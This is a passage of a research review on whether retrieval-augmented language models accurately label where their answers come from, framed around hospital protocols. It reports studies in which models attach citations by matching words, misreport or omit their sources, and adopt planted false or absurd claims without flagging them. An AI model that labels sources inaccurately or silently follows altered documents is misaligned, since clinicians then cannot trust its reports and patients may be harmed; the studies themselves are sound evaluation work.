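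### Citations that follow matching words

A model that attributes an answer to the documents must also select a passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues introduced the term post-rationalization for citations attached after the fact and devised a test for it. They took a short phrase from a model's answer, added it to a passage otherwise unrelated to the claim, and asked the question again. If the model cites the altered passage, it has probably matched words instead of citing the source of its answer.

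They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to give answers with citations. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, in 57% when the search had returned it as relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment and also ran the same prompt without the added words, a control the original experiment lacked. The control showed that figures like the 55% can mean very little, because a passage that the model already cites will still be cited somewhere in the answer with or without the added phrase. The control needs no extra run if the model had not cited the retrieved passage for the claim. Deleting the added words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model did not cite that passage for that claim in its original answer.

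They used this cleaner version as their main test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. A program took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the answer and pasted them onto the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited. The original source stayed in the prompt. The model then answered again, and the program checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage. The case of Heath Ledger and the Batman cartoon came from this test.

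| Question set | Citations that moved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth has web pages and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the web pages or the longer answers lowered the rate. The rate differs fivefold between question sets, so nobody can predict it for hospital protocols. Protocols may be a hard case because hospitals reuse wording. The adult and child ketoacidosis protocols could easily share whole sentences, so the matching words would be there without anyone planting them.

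Training a model to answer correctly did not help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations about as often as the original model. R-Search moved them slightly more often on all four sets, and the increase on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%, was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. The reward did not depend on citations, which was also true for the first version of Chen and colleagues' medical model.

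Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have moved a citation because it was following the prompt, which told it to answer from the passages. After the change, the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It is hard to accept for the cartoon summary, which contained only a fragment of a sentence about Ledger. The experiment also shows only how a model chooses its citations, not where its answers come from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one. Likewise, many of the 86% of citations that did not move on Natural Questions could be well-chosen citations for answers that came from general knowledge.

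van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. Their prompt came close to asking for source labels. It told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite the document for anything it took from there, and to answer without a citation if the document was irrelevant. They gave the model each question twice. For a question about Uganda's capital, one version supplied the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other supplied an unrelated fact of the same form.

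The researchers then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. Early in its processing, the model marked "Uganda" in the question as a word that had also appeared in the document. Later stages passed this signal on, and it strongly influenced whether the model opened a citation or ended the sentence. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

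When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that citing does not have to depend on answering, but does not prove it, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. They also studied only one model, with one short document at a time.

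Their design may also have encouraged the shortcut. The relevant document named Uganda and the irrelevant one presumably did not, so a model could do the task well just by matching names. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Hospital searches constantly return documents like this. When the question is about ketoacidosis, even the passages that don't answer it are likely to contain the word. A model that relied on name matching would credit the protocol almost every time, much as untrained Qwen3-8B did with the FaithEval passages.

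### Whether a clinician needs to know

A clinician could reasonably reply that how the model arrived at its answer doesn't matter to her. A nurse treating a child with ketoacidosis at night needs to know whether the hospital's protocol is to start fluids first. If it is, the label "hospital protocol" is correct and gives her the information she needs. She can also check the rule herself by opening the page.

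This objection is right for everyday use on a ward. Even a label that was perfectly accurate about dependence could mislead a nurse. The model would have advised fluids first even without the protocol, so under Zhou and colleagues' rule the correct line is "RELIED ON: none". The nurse could easily conclude that the protocol has no rule about fluids, though it does. If a hospital can show only one label, it should show whether the documents support the sentence.

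Whether the answer depended on the hospital's source matters most when someone treats the model's agreement as a second opinion. Suppose a department has drafted a new fluid schedule and a doctor asks the assistant whether it is sound. The search returns the draft, and the assistant recommends the same schedule. Its agreement is some evidence that the schedule is right if it would have recommended the same thing without the draft. If it is only repeating the draft, its agreement is almost no evidence, and any error in the draft now appears to be supported by two sources.

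Linzmayer and Elhadad's results suggest how much asserting an answer weakens a model's agreement as evidence that the answer is right. After a bare assertion, GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 49% of the time when it was wrong and more than 88% of the time when it was right, so it was about twice as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which accepted 73% of the wrong assertions, the ratio was at most 1.4. Without the assertion, the models seldom chose those wrong options, so their agreement would have been much stronger evidence.

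Knowing what an answer depended on also matters after a mistake. If the assistant gave a wrong dose because an outdated protocol contains it, the hospital has to correct the protocol. If the dose came from general knowledge, correcting the protocol may change nothing, and the hospital has to change the prompt or the model. A false "hospital protocol" label would lead investigators to the wrong source, but they would see that the dose wasn't there as soon as they opened the document. If the label omitted a protocol that the answer did depend on, the error would be harder to notice because nobody would think to check that protocol.

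In these situations the hospital should run the removal test instead of relying on the label. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise that, when the stakes are high, statements from their own trained models should supplement audits such as rerunning the model, not replace them. They found that a single extra answer without the outside information matched the verdict based on four answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four. A system that asks every question twice, once with documents and once without, already has this extra answer.

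To learn which passage mattered, the hospital would have to ask the question several times without each one. With ten passages and four repeats, one question would need 40 extra answers. A committee reviewing a draft protocol could do this, but a ward assistant could hardly do it for every question.

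## Whether a model keeps track of where its answer came from

If a model kept an accurate internal record of its sources and could report it, there would be no need to ask every question again without the documents. Without such a record, a label could only be a guess from the visible text, however carefully a hospital worded the prompt. In 2026, several teams looked for such a record by reading or editing the numbers that a model computes while it answers.

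### What a model stores as it reads

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At most layers of most models, it computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more weight the model gives the corresponding value. Software saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

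The keys and values a model caches for a question depend on the text before it as well as on the question itself. "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Two runs can therefore contain the same question and answer, word for word, and still differ in their cached state.

### Editing the state after the answer

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models draw on this state when asked where an answer came from. The study used 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a one-sentence document and a question. The researchers instructed it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted its own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After it answered,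 they asked whether the source was "context" (the document) or "knowledge".

The table shows the four kinds of document. The last column shows the result of the removal test, given that the model answers "Paris" when the document is no help.

| Document | Answer | Reported source | Does the answer depend on the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context | No |
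| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context | Yes |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge | No |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge | No |

The researchers kept only the runs that produced the answer and report shown here. In nearly every condition, that was 92–100% of them.

A model might report the source of its answer by rereading the document. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the answer but before the question about its source. In the Tokyo runs, they deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of the sentence about Canada. The models could quote the replacement, but all four still reported "context" every time. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from knowledge, inserting a document that named Paris never changed its report to "context".

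They then paired runs that had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the stored state of the question and answer from a run with the France sentence into a run with the snow sentence, leaving the snow sentence in place. This changed the second run's report from "knowledge" to "context", and copying in the other direction had the reverse effect. The report changed in every eligible case on all four models, but never when both runs had the same kind of document. Because the answer was always "Paris", a check of the answer against the model's general knowledge could not explain the change. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2–100% of reports matched the copied state.

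In three of the four models, the state of the question alone changed at least 75% of reports, while the state of the answer alone changed at most 3%. Most of this trace is therefore in place before the model writes the first word of its answer. The trace could be a record of what the document offered, but the model may also have chosen its answer by then.

Another experiment links the trace to the model's actual choice of source. For the two smaller models, the researchers averaged the difference in stored values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

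d = average of (V with supporting document − V with irrelevant document)

They calculated d separately for each layer, and for the question and the answer. Adding or subtracting three times d after the answer changed 98.9–100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size changed at most 1.1%. They then added or subtracted twice d while the model was answering a prompt that contained a false document. Pushing towards memory made OLMo-3-7B switch from the document's answer to the real one in 71% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 51%, although the prompt told them to trust the document. Pushing towards the document, despite the opposite instruction, switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random changes also switched 24% of OLMo's answers in that direction, so part of its 85% may reflect general disruption.

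These experiments show what a source report depends on, but Afendulev and colleagues state that the work does not establish how accurate such reports are in general. They selected runs in which the report already matched expectations, used one wording of the source question and did not test ordinary retrieval. They also leave open whether the trace records that relevant evidence was available, that the model used it, or both.

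They tried to separate the two by keeping the false document and changing only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" under one prompt and "Paris" under the other. For 48% of the facts with OLMo-3-7B and 78% with Qwen3-8B, the reports matched the source of the answer under both prompts. This suggests that the models were not just detecting a relevant document. But the instructions and answers also differed between the prompts, and either difference could have led to the right report. A clean test would vary the source while keeping the document, instruction and answer the same, as with the fluids sentence in the invented ketoacidosis answer.

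### Reading the source with a probe

If the state contains this information, software might read it directly instead of relying on the model's own report. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes a linear probe that does this. The probe takes the model's internal numbers at one point in the answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates that the answer came from general knowledge, and a low total indicates that it came from the passage.

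Training a probe requires answers whose source is certain, so Brink, Boer and Ulmer left the model only one source for each answer. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, selected names from the passages and asked the model for each name in three different ways without showing it the passage. If the model produced the name even once, they treated it as known and deleted it from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence like "The [description] is called ..." from memory. If the model never produced the name, they left it in the passage and deleted a different one, so that both kinds of passage had a name missing. Their dataset, AttriWiki, has 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

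The probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. This measure averages the F1 scores for the two sources, so a probe cannot do well by always choosing the more common one. Classifiers that received only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. They beat guessing because passages about well-known things tend to use different words from passages about obscure ones, but the internal numbers contain much more information about the source than the wording does.

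In these examples, however, the source always corresponded to whether the passage contained the name and whether the model already knew it, so the probe could have learned to detect either of those instead. The researchers therefore tested the probe on questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset.

- When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe credited general knowledge in 92% of cases. It was not just detecting that the prompt contained a passage.
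- When an irrelevant passage happened to contain the words of the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.724. The presence of the words misled it fairly often.
- When the model knew the answer and the passage also supplied it, the probe credited the passage in 87.1% of cases.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer interpret the last result as a sign that models prefer the passage when both sources are available. The result does show that the probe detects more than whether the model knows a fact, since otherwise it would have attributed these answers to general knowledge. But the model could have used either source, so nobody knows how many of the 87.1% were labelled correctly. Hospitals would most often need the probe for cases like these, where the protocol and the textbook agree.

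Answers that the probe traced to the wrong source were also more likely to be wrong. When the model knew the answer but was given an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more likely if the probe traced the answer to the passage. When only the passage had the answer, errors were about 30% more likely if the probe traced the answer to memory. These are relative increases, and many answers from the right source were still wrong. The larger increase matters to clinicians because a poor search can return an irrelevant passage. If a search returned an adult protocol for a question about a child, for example, the model could give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right.

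*Cited but Unused* found weaker evidence that the source can be identified, though it examined output probabilities, not the internal numbers that the probes use. With the passages in the prompt, neither the probability that the model gave to a disputed value nor its uncertainty about alternatives helped to identify the source. Comparing probabilities with and without the passages did help, but mainly because it showed whether the model could produce the value unaided. Among values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided, the best signal scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper concludes that its detector measures what the model had already learned, not which source it used. If a hospital had used the detector to flag suspect citations, fewer than half of the flags would have been correct, even at the best setting.

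### Recognizing a document from training

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study cases where the document and the model's memory agree, so the output doesn't show which one it came from. They run the model with and without the document, subtract one set of internal numbers from the other, and measure how far the difference points in a chosen direction at each of several layers. A classifier then combines these measurements.

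On nine models, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the document's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. The classifier predicted whether the document had been part of the model's training, though. The researchers tested it on 250 passages, half from Wikipedia before March 2017, which they assumed were in the training data, and half from after February 2018, which they assumed were not.

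Knowing whether a model was trained on a page does not show where a particular answer came from, because the model can take the answer from the copy in its prompt even if it was trained on the page, or know the fact from elsewhere without having seen the page. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method cannot certify the source of any single answer.

Even the evidence about exposure is uncertain. The nine models came out in 2024 and had probably trained on plenty of Wikipedia text from after 2018, so the classifier may partly have separated older passages from newer ones. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores only a little, which suggests that the classifier wasn't simply detecting differences in subject, but it could still have been detecting differences in age. On MIMIR, a different set of seen and unseen Wikipedia passages, the method did no better than chance.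 Yu and colleagues attribute this to how MIMIR was split into seen and unseen passages.

The method would be of little use for hospital protocols in any case. A protocol that never left the hospital's network was not in the training data, so a perfect detector would class it as unseen. But the model could still have learned the same advice, such as giving fluids before insulin, from textbooks.

### Source memory over a conversation

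A clinician might not ask about a source until several questions later. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested how delay affects a simpler kind of source memory. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. The researchers gave six open models word pairs in which either the user supplied both words or the model had to invent the second. They then asked the models who had produced the second word.

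All six models identified every word they had invented when asked straight away. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 48% to 100%, partly because some models had copied the supplied word incorrectly. In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.57. Without feedback, the models tended to label words as supplied, including most of those they had invented. Only Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, distinguished the two kinds of word well.

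Telling the models after each response whether they were right brought both rates to about 57%, but did not improve overall accuracy. Gemma 3 12B began giving systematically reversed answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence no longer indicated whether they were correct.

A higher limit on prompt length might have prevented some of these failures. Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of some of the longer conversations. The task also differs from labelling sources in a hospital, because both kinds of word appeared in the conversation, whereas general knowledge comes from training. The researchers did not test retrieved documents. Still, the results support asking for a label along with the answer rather than ten questions later.

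The transplant experiments point to another problem with late questions. Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document but kept the state the model had built while reading it. Hospital software might leave old passages out of later prompts to save space. The model would then process the earlier question and answer afresh without those passages, so its new state could not contain a trace of them. If a nurse then asked whether the advice about the second cannula came from the protocol, the model could rely only on the words still in the conversation.

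### Why good traces can go with poor labels

The transplant results seem inconsistent with *Did the Model Use That?*, in which eleven commercial models had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.66. Part of the gap comes from the definition of a correct label. If a model reads "The capital of France is Paris", answers "Paris" and reports the document as its source, the label is reasonable if it means that the document supports the answer. It is false if it means that the answer depended on the document, because the model would have said "Paris" anyway.

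A model could have an intact trace of relevant documents and still score no better than chance on whether its answers depended on them. Suppose a tester uses only the Paris and Tokyo documents from the table above, and the model labels its answers "context" in both cases, as Afendulev and colleagues expected. Under the removal test, the label is right for every Tokyo answer and wrong for every Paris answer. The model's balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

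This does not justify the omissions by most of the commercial models, since a source label, however defined, should include any suggestion that changed the answer. Qwen3-8B, which was tested in both studies, credited documents far more readily than it credited users, so its reports depend on how the information reached it as well as on any trace it keeps of the source.

Information can also be present in a model without reaching its answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's internal numbers while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate for guessing. By the end of training, accuracy was 99.1% for the probe and 89.6% for the model, but the model's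 accuracy was only 37.7% when the disturbance entered a few layers later. The task is artificial, and a probe could find some of the information even in an untrained network. A probe's success on AttriWiki therefore doesn't mean that the model can put the same information into a label.

A correct label also doesn't necessarily mean that the model consulted its internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined tests in which models seemed to report on their own internal activity. The right answers were often predictable from the prompt alone, and when the researchers removed that link, the models' accuracy fell to near chance. The training method in *Did the Model Use That?* greatly improved the labels, but the paper doesn't claim that the models introspect. The trained models may have learned to estimate from the question whether they would have known the answer.

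A label written inside an answer may draw on other cues, such as the matching names that van Dort and Heuss found behind Llama-3.1-8B's citations. Afendulev and colleagues asked for the source separately, after the answer, and always used a single short document, whereas Ansari and colleagues' template calls for labels in the answer and puts five to ten passages in the prompt. When van Dort and Heuss moved from one document to questions that required several, the model cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of 6,808 cases. Their strict count missed some incorrectly formatted citations, but strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing raised the figure only to 2.4%.

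An accurate label therefore looks possible in principle for a simple question with one document, if the label means that the document supplied the answer. There is much less evidence that a label can accurately show whether the model read a rule in the document or already knew it.

### What a hospital can inspect

A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet can only send and receive text. It cannot read the model's hidden numbers or edit its cache, so it cannot attach a probe or repeat the transplant experiments. *Cited but Unused* notes that closed frontier models do not even expose the token probabilities that the paper's weaker method needs. Only the company that runs the model could build this kind of source detector, and the hospital would have to trust the company's tests of it.

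An open model running on the hospital's own computers, such as the one Ansari and colleagues fine-tuned, gives full access. Yu and colleagues' prototype detector averaged about a quarter of a second per check, though nobody has tried it in real use. Building a detector would be harder than running one. Each model needs its own probe, which often has to be retrained after the model is trained further. The hospital would also have to find out which of its rules the model had already learned before it could create reliable examples.

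AttriWiki's method also depends on names, and Brink, Boer and Ulmer report that their probe struggles when an answer contains no clear name. Much of a protocol consists of doses, thresholds and instructions about order, such as "Start fluids before insulin." None of these teams tested their methods on clinical documents.

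## Labels when hospital documents and general knowledge disagree

Researchers call a disagreement between the hospital's protocol and the textbook a knowledge conflict. In a conflict, the source label may be the clinician's only way to tell which of the two treatments she is reading about. A wrong label rarely changes the treatment a child gets when the protocol and the textbook agree.

The model can follow the document, follow its general knowledge, or report both and name the conflict. Suppose a hospital's ketoacidosis protocol sets a four-hour interval for potassium checks, while the model learned a two-hour interval in training. (Both intervals are invented and are not medical advice.)

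| Response | Answer the clinician might read |
|---|---|
| Follow the document | Check potassium every four hours (hospital protocol). |
| Follow general knowledge | Check potassium every two hours (general knowledge). |
| Report both | Check potassium every four hours (hospital protocol). The usual interval is two hours (general knowledge). These conflict, so confirm which applies. |

The first two answers have accurate labels, but neither shows the clinician that a second interval exists.

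### What "prioritize hospital-specific protocols" leaves open

Ansari and colleagues' instruction to prioritize hospital protocols calls for the first response. It allows the third but doesn't call for it. It doesn't cover what to do when a protocol is outdated or wrong, or when two hospital documents conflict.

Hospitals often have good reasons to depart from national guidance. *Clean & Clear* (2025) explains that University College London Hospital broadly bases its guidelines on NICE's, but may recommend different antibiotics for urinary infections because of the bacteria found locally. Other departures may serve no local purpose. *German Hypothermia Registry Improves Clinician Confidence* reports a 2025 survey of 222 physicians about cooling newborns deprived of oxygen at birth. Of these physicians, 53.6% used their own clinic's procedures and 44.1% used national guidelines, but 88.3%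 fully agreed that they wanted a uniform national protocol.

Some local documents are poor. *Non-Invasive Ventilation Therapy Implementation in Medical Wards* found that Australian hospitals' instructions for breathing support varied substantially and had limited alignment with major guidelines. A nurse interviewed for *Nurses' Perspectives on the Non-Pharmacological Management of Oral Mucositis in Onco-Hematological Care* called her ward's protocols "poorly updated". Even a copy of a good guideline can become outdated. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. A hospital that still stored the previous edition would give its model obsolete advice.

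General knowledge can also be the weaker source. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions, even though thresholds and approved drugs vary by country. There may not be one standard answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing heart disease in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

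A disagreement can mean that the hospital made a deliberate choice, that its document is outdated or mistaken, or that the model's training data was outdated or came from another country. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a paper on web search, argues that different kinds of conflict call for different responses, but the template has one rule for all of them.

### Trial reports with the treatment swapped

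*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) tested how far models follow medical evidence that makes no sense. It used 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than another, and comes with the relevant trial reports.

GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The replacement was a made-up word, a real treatment for something else, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as heroin. Three replacements failed, leaving 809 altered items. DisentQA used a similar swap to alter its documents.

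One trial tested ibuprofen in children with ear infections. In the altered report, which replaced the drug's name with "hammer", 7% of the treated children were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of those given a placebo. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, concluded that the hammer relieved pain better and cited the study. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer but wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)".

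The other seven models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered with the question alone, with the trial reports added, and with the reports plus one of two instructions. One instruction was to be sceptical and lean towards "Uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible, and the other was to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer.

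Mo and colleagues found that the models never refused to answer. The models answered "Uncertain" about altered treatments more often when they had only the question than when they also had the reports. With the reports, they answered much as they had about the real treatments. Assigning the models an expert role made no difference. When the models were instructed to be sceptical, swapping the treatment raised the share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model.

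When the reports were present, the models also almost never said outright that the treatment was implausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the reasoning in each response for signs that the model had noticed something odd. Up to 80% of responses about toxic substances showed no awareness or hesitation.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests one reason. Mo and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish the model's internal representations of everyday objects from those of treatments, then applied it to the word "toaster" throughout an altered report. After about six mentions, the probe classified "toaster" as a treatment, but it did not when the researchers inserted the word into random sentences from other trials. The experiment tested only one word in one model, but it suggests that a document can weaken the knowledge a model would need to identify the document's errors.

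The models were asked what the studies showed, and the hammer answer is a correct reading of the altered report. Accepting a made-up word is also reasonable, since a new drug can have any name. Still, a clinician would expect an assistant to mention that the treatment was a hammer. A label could not have given that warning. HuatuoGPT's citation was probably right, since the report supported its conclusion and the model would hardly have reached that conclusion without the report.

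### Errors that are harder to spot

A real protocol is more likely to contain a wrong dose than an obviously absurd error. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, altered drug doses and other facts in the passages it gave to models. The models often adopted the altered value, but did so less often when it was further from the correct one.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy across eleven model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. After the addition, models got wrong 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. That rate was 69.5% when the sentence was attributed to an authority such as a guideline, discharge note or standard operating procedure, and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's belief. With no source given, the rate was 65.2%, so the difference may arise mainly because models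 discount patients' beliefs, rather than because they defer to protocols.

Adding a true sentence in support of the right answer helped a great deal, lowering the rate to 18.7% even when false sentences supported all the other options. A hospital might therefore benefit from retrieving the national guideline along with its own protocol. In *HealthContradict* (2025), however, all the models did worse with one correct and one incorrect document than with no documents. One medical model's accuracy also differed by 5.9 percentage points depending on which document came first.

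These tests count every switch to the added claim as a failure because the claim was false. On a ward, the hospital often wants the model to switch. *Task Matters* (2025) shows more generally that the same passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for following the text or using general knowledge. A model that resisted every conflicting sentence would do well on *MedMisBench* but ignore legitimate local rules. Neither *MedMisBench* nor *HealthContradict* tested a protocol that rightly departs from national guidance, so their results cannot show whether models can tell a legitimate local protocol from a mistake.

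### How often models disclose a conflict

A model that cannot determine which source is right can still flag that they differ. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) do this without being asked. The researchers selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model could reliably answer, then generated documents arguing for a wrong answer to each.

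In a multiple-choice test that also used two older question sets, about a third of the models' answers mentioned the conflict. When models mentioned it, they were much more likely to keep their original, correct answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without comment. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

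Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models mentioned nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers most need to be told about. The models also separated the document's claims from their own additions less clearly as the documents became more formal. Hospital protocols are formal, so source labels may be less reliable for them, although the researchers did not ask for labels or use a system prompt.

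### An accurate label on an outdated sentence

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* covers ten German rheumatology chatbots for patients, each limited to the latest valid German guideline on one disease. The chatbots gave 6,291 answers between September 2025 and January 2026.

One answer stated that no Janus kinase (JAK) inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. That matched the guideline but not current approvals. One user, possibly commenting on this answer, wrote that "Rinvoq and Xeljanz are approved for ankylosing spondylitis". Both drugs are JAK inhibitors.

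The chatbots displayed their sources, and a separate step matched each sentence in the answer to a supporting passage. A label crediting the outdated sentence about JAK inhibitors to the guideline would have been correct, even though the sentence was false. Including the guideline's date would have been more useful. For example, "The guideline, published before these approvals, lists no approved JAK inhibitors" is accurate and gives the patient a reason to check further.

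The study also found that some clinically appropriate answers drew on GPT-4o's general knowledge, although the prompt told the model to keep strictly to the guideline. Yet the model did not draw on that knowledge when the guideline was outdated. The study therefore rated correctness separately from adherence to the guideline. A model judge rated 79.1% of the answers fully correct and 14.9% partly correct, a category that included outdated details.

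This was a single reported sentence, and the study does not report how many answers had the same fault. But *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations, even when they could endorse current ones. The paper suggests that retrieval may make this worse if the retrieved text does not clearly state that the advice has changed.

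### Asking a model to name the conflict

A hospital could instruct the model to report any disagreement between a hospital document and general knowledge. The prompt in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has the model compare each supplied fact with its general knowledge and write short notes. Each note gives the fact's number and is marked "confirm" or "contradict", and notes marked "contradict" also include the model's version of the fact. The facts come from a database rather than clinical documents, but the format could work for a protocol.

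A test of such a prompt needs to score whether the answer discloses the conflict, as well as whether it is correct. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gives a simple example in which a memo and a later notice have different dates for the same event. An answer scores 1 if it reports both dates and points out the conflict, and 0 if it gives only one. A conflict between a document and general knowledge is harder to point out, because the model has to recall the other answer itself instead of reading it in a second document.

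The closest medical tests suggest that instructions help only somewhat. Zhou, Zou and colleagues warned three models that added medical context might be false or outdated. With the warning, a false sentence overturned a correct answer 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points less often, but many failures remained.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested an instruction to prioritize one source. For each of 1,709 revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the new recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases but applied it fully in only 77.9%.

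The researchers then told the small model Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old advice. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. The share that applied the revision fully rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Old advice in the prompt is not the same as general knowledge, but the result suggests that "prioritize" may be too imprecise an instruction. A model can use the right document and still omit a condition, such as which patients a new dose is for.

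Mo and colleagues instead gave two small models more information. In one version, a detector flagged implausible claims in the evidence. In the other, the model received the answer it had given earlier without the evidence. Both versions slightly increased the models' uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the altered reports. If a hospital generates a separate answer without documents, it should therefore show that answer to the clinician rather than rely on the model to reconcile it with the documents.

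### Deference and independence

The argument for deferring to hospital documents is that hospitals write protocols so that staff on a ward treat patients consistently. If a model overrode rules that conflicted with its general knowledge, it would make exceptions that nobody had approved and that could change with the next model. Deference also makes auditing easier. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that audit patient records, treats an institution's protocol as a possible "governing policy" and keeps line numbers with each passage. An auditor can then tell whether a conclusion is based on the policy or just happens to be right.

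The protocol will also usually be the better source. The most accurate configuration in *MedMisBench* answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly. Suppose that a protocol is right 98% of the time (an invented figure) and that its errors are independent of the model's. Then the protocol is right and the model wrong in about 16% of cases (0.98 × 0.165), and the reverse is true in about 1.7% (0.02 × 0.835), so the protocol would be right in roughly nine in ten of these disagreements. The margin could be narrower on a ward, where questions are often easier than exam questions.

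The argument for independence is about the remaining one in ten. A mistake in a protocol can affect every patient it covers until someone notices, and if the model follows the protocol without comment, nobody has a reason to check it. *Position* (2026), a paper criticizing medical AI for neglecting treatment outcomes, points out that clinicians routinely have to resolve conflicts among guidelines, new evidence and their own experience. They cannot do this if the assistant doesn't tell them about the conflict.

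The two sides are compatible if the hospital separates what the answer recommends from what it discloses, so that the assistant recommends the protocol's interval and still reports the other one. For the potassium question, a label that does both might read: "Every four hours (hospital ketoacidosis protocol, section 3, revised March 2023). General knowledge differs: every two hours." An auditor can trace the recommendation to a particular version of the protocol, and a clinician can see that this version is three years old and conflicts with general knowledge.

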